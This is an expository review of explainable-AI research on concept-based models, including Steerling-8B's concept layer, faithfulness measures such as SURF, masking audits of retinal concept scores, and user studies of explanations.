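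The new labels serve to train a hierarchical model, which builds the embedding for "contains vegetables" from those of its sub-concepts. To estimate the probability of the broad concept, it combines the most likely sub-concept that implies vegetables, *p*⁺, with the most likely one that implies their absence, *p*⁻:

$$p=\tfrac12\,(p^{+}+1-p^{-})$$

If onions have a probability of 0.9, carrots 0.2 and the strongest sign of absence 0.3, the probability of vegetables is (0.9 + (1 − 0.3))/2 = 0.8. A user can correct either "contains vegetables" or "contains onions". Hill and colleagues report competitive accuracy on several datasets, including artificial kitchen scenes whose contents are known exactly, and say that interventions at both levels improved accuracy. They also report that people in a user study could interpret the discovered sub-concepts.

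The method uses leakage to find details, such as onions, that the label "contains vegetables" doesn't specify. Naming these details lets people see and correct them. But the final step still receives embeddings, which can contain more than the sub-concepts the method found. The formula also assumes that vegetables are present only if one of the listed kinds is. If the autoencoder missed leeks, *p*⁺ could be low for a picture of leek soup.

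### A language model with a concept layer

A bird classifier needs about a hundred concepts, but a language model needs far more because it writes about many more subjects. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built the list of concepts from tags extracted from millions of documents and trained a separate model to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

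The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final layer that scores the next tokens. It splits the transformer's activation *h* into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, which have names. The second is a similar sum for about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the final layer is linear, the score of any token *y* splits in the same way, with *W*ᵧ as that token's weights:

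$$\ell_y=\hat k^{\mathsf T}W_y+\hat u^{\mathsf T}W_y+\varepsilon^{\mathsf T}W_y$$

The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a complete explanation has at most 160 concept scores and one residual.

The split is exact because ε is defined as the difference between *h* and the other two parts, so even random concept directions would give an exact split. Unless someone intervenes, the final layer also receives the original activation *h* unchanged, so the concept layer is not a strict bottleneck. Its value depends on how small the residual is.

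To encourage a small residual, training sometimes deletes it. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the three contributions to a token's score and compute the share that comes from concepts. This share was 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after further training on a different mix of text, and 89.3% after the model had learned to follow instructions, which leaves 10.7% for the residual in the final model.

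The 89.3% figure can understate the residual's effect on a score because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In an invented example, the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. Concepts then account for 9/10 of the total size of the contributions, but the residual provides half of the final score of 2. The figure also counts known and unknown concepts together, so the named concepts alone account for less than 89.3%. Removing the residual would raise the share to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because removing it reduced the model's abilities too much.

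The names fit moderately well. A language model rated how well each concept's name matches the tokens it promotes most, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. Leakage remains possible, since a direction named "sports" could also carry information about gender. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues often replaced predicted concepts with the true labels early in training, and penalised overlap between the known and unknown parts. The overlap measure still rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training.

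The model adds up the concepts' contributions, so any combination of words such as "not bad" has to be handled earlier, inside the transformer. The concept layer might show only "praise" and not how the transformer derived it from those words.

### What the concept layer costs

The table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, released from 2023 to early 2025. The figures are average benchmark scores in percent.

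| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of other models | Range of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| After instruction training, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

Steerling-8B was about 11% below the average before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards. Madsen and colleagues call it competitive because the base models in the comparison were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a fair point, but the models also differ in data and design, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer.

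To isolate the concept layer's effect, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it at several computing budgets. They conclude that the layer raises error by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The smallest models make this hard to judge, because the layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts small models with the layer at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, so they appear to improve faster as they grow. The trend predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72, but it doesn't show how well the same model would have done without the layer.

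Users can also intervene by adding a concept's direction to the activations. For 72 concepts, a language model judge rated the concept's presence and the text's quality, each from 0 to 2. Before the further training, adding the direction scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. The further training included four short phases that taught the model to respond to added directions. Afterward, adding the direction scored 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality, so it expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt had but still produced worse text. The four phases may have helped quality more than presence. In a shorter trial, quality was 0.99 without them and 1.14 with them, while presence was 1.21 without them and 1.24 with them.

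### Built in or added afterwards

Madsen and colleagues argue that post hoc methods are used to find something that ordinary training never created, which would explain why classifiers detect concepts the model doesn't use and why autoencoders give different results between runs. Even a perfect explanation describes only one of many possible models, since two models with nearly the same accuracy can use a feature in opposite ways. Training a model with concepts fixes the units in advance and gives users a defined way to change them.

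Koh and colleagues found that linear classifiers reading bird attributes from an ordinary network got 9.3% wrong, compared with about 3% for concept bottleneck models. In another experiment, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared on many backgrounds, and the background was less useful for predicting wing colour than for predicting species. Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts might not give this protection.

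Steerling-8B also has an advantage for explanations based on masking. It was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so the mask token appeared in training as a marker for missing information. For many other models, the baseline used to replace an input never appeared in training.

But a concept built into a model can be as misleading as one found after training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used attribution maps to check what concept scores respond to. Sinha and Zhang report that it found the scores also depended on irrelevant areas such as the background, and that a later study found models still predicted concepts when the relevant part of the image was covered. A fixed list of concepts makes explanations from different models easier to compare, but doesn't ensure that "has wings" carries the same information in each model.

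The case for a bottleneck is strongest when experts already agree on the concepts, as with arthritis, and the model has not yet been trained. Post hoc methods are still needed to find concepts nobody thought to list, such as a watermark, and to explain models already in use. If a hospital trained a bottleneck model on the same X-rays as its existing system, the new model's concepts would not explain the old system's mistakes.

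## Whether the explanations are faithful and help people

An explanation can match what the model computes, make sense to a reader, and help that reader do a task better. It can also have one of these properties without the others, though researchers often treat one as evidence for the rest. For "not bad", the list "+2, 0" is easy to read but wrong about what the model does with either word alone. The full list of dividends is exactly right, but it has more than a million entries for a 20-word sentence. A doctor may fully understand a correct explanation and still make the same diagnoses as before.

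Faithfulness, understanding and usefulness each need their own test. To test whether an explanation matches the model, researchers use it to predict the model's output on masked inputs. For example, the list "+2, 0" predicts +2 for "not" alone and 0 for "bad" alone, while the model gives −1 and −3. Or they delete the parts the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. To test understanding, researchers ask people to predict the model's answers to new inputs. To test usefulness, they give people a task, such as finding a fault that the researchers planted in the model.

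In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was still unclear how to evaluate explanations. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they trust the model when they should, or what they report about their understanding and trust. It cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that the results often conflict.

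### Explanations made of random concepts

A measure of faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) avoid this problem by looking only at the final layer of an image classifier. For each class, this layer computes how far the activation extends in one direction and multiplies the result by a number. An explanation that lists these directions as concepts and these numbers as their importance is perfect by construction. Kumar and Ahuja then randomize the importances, and next the concepts as well. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation the highest possible score and lower the score at each step.

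They compared three measures. Each turns an explanation back into class scores with a formula called a surrogate and compares these with the network's own scores. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}$$

Here *c*ᵢₖ is the amount of concept *k* for class *i* in the image, and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for that class. The other two measures don't use the importances and instead rebuild the network's activation from the concept amounts. The measure from ICE, a forerunner of CRAFT, uses the concept method's own reconstruction. ConceptSHAP's measure, completeness, trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation.

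The table shows how often each surrogate and the original network gave the highest score to the same class. The last column is the error in SURF's class probabilities, from 0 (no error) to 1 (the maximum error).

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF | Error in SURF's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
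| Random importances and concepts | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure scored the random explanation far above the perfect one. A trained network can often recover an activation from its amounts along random directions, so a high score is weak evidence that the concepts are good. The perfect explanation's score of 9.0% probably comes from failed training, since its concept amounts almost determine the answer. ICE's measure responded to random concepts and failed only when the importances were random.

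Kumar and Ahuja conclude that only SURF passes the check. They did not apply the check to deletion tests, which they reject for other reasons. The check also favours SURF, because SURF's formula has the same form as the layer it has to reproduce.

SURF penalizes errors in the size of the scores as well as in their order. Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 4 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 98% and 2%. An explanation that yields scores of 0.4 and 0 has the right order but gives probabilities of 60% and 40%, an error of 0.38. This may be why random importances raised the error to 0.862 even though the top class was still right for 97.5% of the images.

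Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts without labels, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top class as the network | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. One cause is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, and SURF then applies those concepts to images of every other class. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD also depend on a remainder that an explanation cannot show the user. On other tasks, the autoencoder reproduced a network's estimates of people's ages with an average error of 3.67 years, and MCD reproduced a network's judgements about facial attributes better than the autoencoder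 did.

This verdict may be too harsh, depending on what the user asks. Errors in the scores of unrelated classes matter little when explaining why a network answered "zebra", and four of the methods nearly always reproduced the top class. But a user who asks why it answered "husky" and not "wolf" needs a method that gets both scores right.

The verdict on CRAFT is also open to dispute. SURF uses CRAFT's importance scores as weights in a sum, but the scores are shares of variation, so a poor result does not prove that CRAFT ranks the concepts wrongly. Kumar and Ahuja would reply that readers have to connect the concepts to the answer in their heads, and that a measure with a complicated surrogate hides how hard this is.

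### A July in winter

One objection to deleting parts of an input is that it can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a network's behaviour is unpredictable. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) gives an example from a model of bicycle rentals, in which changing the month in a record without changing the season can produce a July in winter.

Such inputs can distort interaction scores more than scores for single features. Suppose a model scores the baseline, January in winter, at 0 and July in summer at 3. Calculating the joint term for month and season also requires scores for January in summer and July in winter, which cannot exist. The table shows four invented models that give the same scores for every real day.

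| Model | July, winter | January, summer | Joint term | Shapley values of month and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3, 0 |

Models A, B and C have the same Shapley values, but their joint terms range from −3 to +3. If a model scores both impossible days too high by the same amount, the errors cancel in the Shapley values and add up in the joint term. Unequal errors, as in model D, change the Shapley values too. All these numbers describe the models correctly, so they are faithful in a narrow sense, but the differences between them do not affect any prediction for a real day.

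Someone can also exploit this gap. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide that it used an undesirable feature on real ones.

Erasing concepts creates the same problem inside the network. In the earlier example with two overlapping directions, one method of erasing "stripes" left an activation with 2.5 parts of "horse shape". If no photograph produces such an activation, the output may change because the activation is unusual rather than because the stripes are gone. A joint score for two concepts requires three altered activations, any of which may be unrealistic.

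Kleinau and colleagues use only real records, which avoids the difficulty of estimating realistic replacement values. Their tool, FINCH, explains a prediction by averaging the model's predictions over records similar to the case being explained. The averages therefore also reflect whatever else those records have in common. In data on Titanic passengers, FINCH gave a different curve for ticket class than a standard plot that changes only the class. The researchers suggest that first-class passengers had other advantages too, so FINCH's curve does not isolate the model's use of class.

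### Blacking out parts of a retina

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) uses masking to audit concept scores. It examines two systems that report whether a retinal photograph shows lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures.

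The test used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public collections. The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how the concept scores changed. They fitted boosted trees to predict these changes from which regions were blacked out, giving more weight to images closer to the original. They also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much the new explanations overlapped with the original ones.

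| Test | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the trees (*R*²), average | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between masking blood vessels and change in their score | 0.14–0.51 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Overlap after adding a date, optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Overlap after adding a date, lesions | 0.43–0.60 | 0.98–1.00 |

The ranges cover the four collections. Neither system was more reliable throughout, and Mollapour and colleagues conclude that users should check each concept separately.

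A good fit did not show that a concept score came from the right part of the image. For lesions in one collection, the trees predicted the changes in MedSAM's score with an *R*² of 0.89, but the regions they rated as important matched the real lesions worse than chance (0.18, where chance is 0.5). MedSAM may have responded to the wrong parts of the image, or a seventh of a photograph may be too coarse a unit for small lesions. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-VL are unsafe to use, because many numbers in that part of the table match fit scores elsewhere in the paper to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

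Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black regions can create patterns no real eye would show. They tested only whether concept scores respond to the image, and no doctors took part. Neither system made a diagnosis, so the audit cannot show whether a diagnosis would depend on these concepts.

### Forecasting the model's answers

People in the CRAFT study tried to forecast a network's answers, and CRAFT's concepts helped them in some tasks but not in others. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test to text classifiers and divides it into three phases. The forecaster first reads a description of the task and sometimes a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer. Finally, it forecasts the answers for new texts without any explanations, since these could reveal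 the answer.

Language models, mainly GPT-4o mini, made the forecasts so that the study could compare more methods than would be practical with people. It covered 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, prompts and explanation methods. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second, and two other standard ways of finding directions ranked below giving no explanation. Matrix factorisation also ranked first when two Gemini models made the forecasts.

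Explanations made no measurable difference to GPT-4o mini's forecasts of the classifier's answers when the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon". They helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". The researchers suggest that, when given the real names, GPT-4o mini ignored the concepts and classified the inputs itself. People could do the same, since anyone who can tell a wolf from a husky can forecast a good classifier's answers fairly well without understanding how it works. Forecasts are more informative about that understanding for inputs on which the classifier makes mistakes.

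The forecasting scores rose with measures of faithfulness and fell with measures of complexity, so they seem to reflect a balance of the two. But Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a test in which people inferred a classifier's answers from its explanations. They were right for 98.3% of beer reviews and 86.7% of news texts with the paper's own method, ECO-Concept, and for 83.3% and 78.3% with ConceptSHAP. The test measures how clearly an explanation conveys the answer, and inferring the answer this way is easier than predicting it without an explanation. A list of concepts that included "terrible smell" would point people to the right rating even if the classifier had never used the smell.

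### Walking or standing on the tracks

People can also misread what a concept shows. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 participants to judge a system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. Each participant saw 60 photographs, each with a verdict and five snippets of other pictures that supposedly showed what the system had detected. The system was not real, and Müller chose the snippets by hand to control how they differed from the photograph.

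The table shows the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, and each type's average rating across all scenes. Participants rated how well the system had done its job, from 0 to 100.

| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalising | people on tracks, doing different things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
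| Wrong relation | people walking, on the tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | people in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller had expected the generalising concepts to do as well as the precise ones, because generalising suggests that the system has learned what makes a scene dangerous. But participants rated them about the same as concepts that always got the action wrong. When participants named the concepts in their own words, they mentioned the tracks in about 94% of cases for the generalising type and 96% for the wrong-action type, but an action in only 37% and 35%. They clearly noticed errors about the tracks, but they considered the action a minor detail, and getting it wrong lowered their ratings no more than generalising did.

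The ratings also depended strongly on whether participants agreed with the verdict. They gave 44 to 51 points to an irrelevant concept next to a verdict they agreed with, but only 33 to 41 to a precise concept next to a verdict they rejected. Participants were free to take the verdict into account, but this makes such ratings a poor measure of the explanation alone. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and railway staff might pay more attention to what people on the tracks are doing.

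### Showing people an interaction

There is less evidence on whether people benefit from interaction scores. FINCH draws interactions as curves. For bicycle rentals, the first curve shows the average prediction for each hour of the day, with peaks at rush hour. Restricting the records to weekends replaces these peaks with one in the afternoon, and adding winter lowers the curve. An optional view splits each change into two parts:

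$$f_{\text{new}}(h)=f_{\text{old}}(h)+a+g(h)$$

The constant *a* is the main effect of winter, which lowers the curve by the same amount at every hour *h*. The rest, *g*(*h*), is the interaction, which lowers winter rentals further in the morning and raises them slightly in the evening.

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine learning experts, one of whom had helped to plan it. The experts gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and agreed that it helped them understand the model. All five struggled with the view that separates the interaction from the main effect, although three eventually felt they understood it. No comparison group used single-feature scores, so the study cannot show that FINCH is more useful than SHAP. The experts' difficulty supports the earlier criticism that a departure from simple addition is a poor way to describe an effect to people.

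*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) comes closer to a comparison. It studies words that have a surprising effect on a sentiment model. "Problems" might count as positive, for example, because many satisfied customers write "no problems". Without help, participants correctly judged the direction of such effects 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They correctly judged whether the model should rely on the word only 25% of the time. They did best when they saw information about the word's distribution together with either example texts or common patterns of use. Context therefore helped people make sense of a single word's score, but they saw that context as text, not as a score for a combination of words.

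A stronger test would randomly assign people to see either single-feature scores or interaction scores for the same model, then ask them to predict its outputs. The inputs should include cases where the two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions, such as "bad" without "not".

### Finding a planted fault

Researchers plant a fault by training a network to rely on a cue it should ignore, so they know the right answer when they ask people what the network uses. In the early study with captions on photographs, people who saw heatmaps did little better than guessing. People who saw CRP's concepts noticed a network's reliance on a black border in about 90% of cases, but they also suspected this reliance in about 27% of the cases where there was none.

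Such false alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 networks are faulty because they rely on the border. People would flag about nine of them, but also about 25 of the 90 sound networks, so only about a quarter of their alarms would be right. That is still better than with integrated gradients, where the same calculation gives one in ten, the same as picking networks at random.

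Participants in both studies knew which cue was in question, so neither study shows whether people would notice an unexpected one. Bad explanations may even hinder users. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an earlier study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well a system performed.

None of the faults in these studies depended on a combination of features. An example would be a model that refuses loans only to applicants who are both under 25 and from a certain district. Scores for single features could spread this effect over age and district so that each looks harmless. Planting such a rule would therefore be a fair way to test whether interaction scores help.

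### How long an explanation should be

A more faithful explanation usually needs more terms. SPEX used roughly 80 terms on reviews of over 1,000 words and still left much of the model's behaviour unexplained. But most participants in the Ramaswamy study wanted no more than 32 concepts. Kumar and Ahuja cite psychological research showing that people can hold only a few items in working memory.

How much a short list of contributions leaves out depends on the model. If each contribution to a score is half the size of the one before, the five largest make up 97% of the total. If 100 contributions are equal, any five make up 5%.

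Adding terms does not always help, either. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, though their gains levelled off. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods gained little or got worse. MCD can explain more with fewer concepts because each concept may cover several directions, but this makes each one harder to understand, which is why other researchers developed HU-MCD. The number of terms is therefore only a rough measure of how hard an explanation is to use.

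Others argue that the best length for an explanation depends on the user's task. A rejected loan applicant may need to know only the one change that would reverse the decision, while a developer looking for a watermark may be willing to read hundreds of concepts. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a method called COGAM that trades accuracy against the mental effort an explanation requires. It also reports a study suggesting that people understand a model more accurately if they see a general explanation before the details of single cases.

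The results of Poché and colleagues give this view some support. Their forecasters often did best with a large dictionary of concepts, but the prompts showed only concepts above an importance threshold. The number of concepts a method finds can therefore be chosen separately from the number a person reads, and a tool can let users ask for more.

But letting users choose doesn't always improve their decisions. In one experiment the survey covers, 199 people recruited online understood a model of university admissions better with an interactive explanation than with a fixed one. In another, on predicting reoffending and people's professions, interactive explanations improved decisions only slightly and may have reinforced participants' biases.
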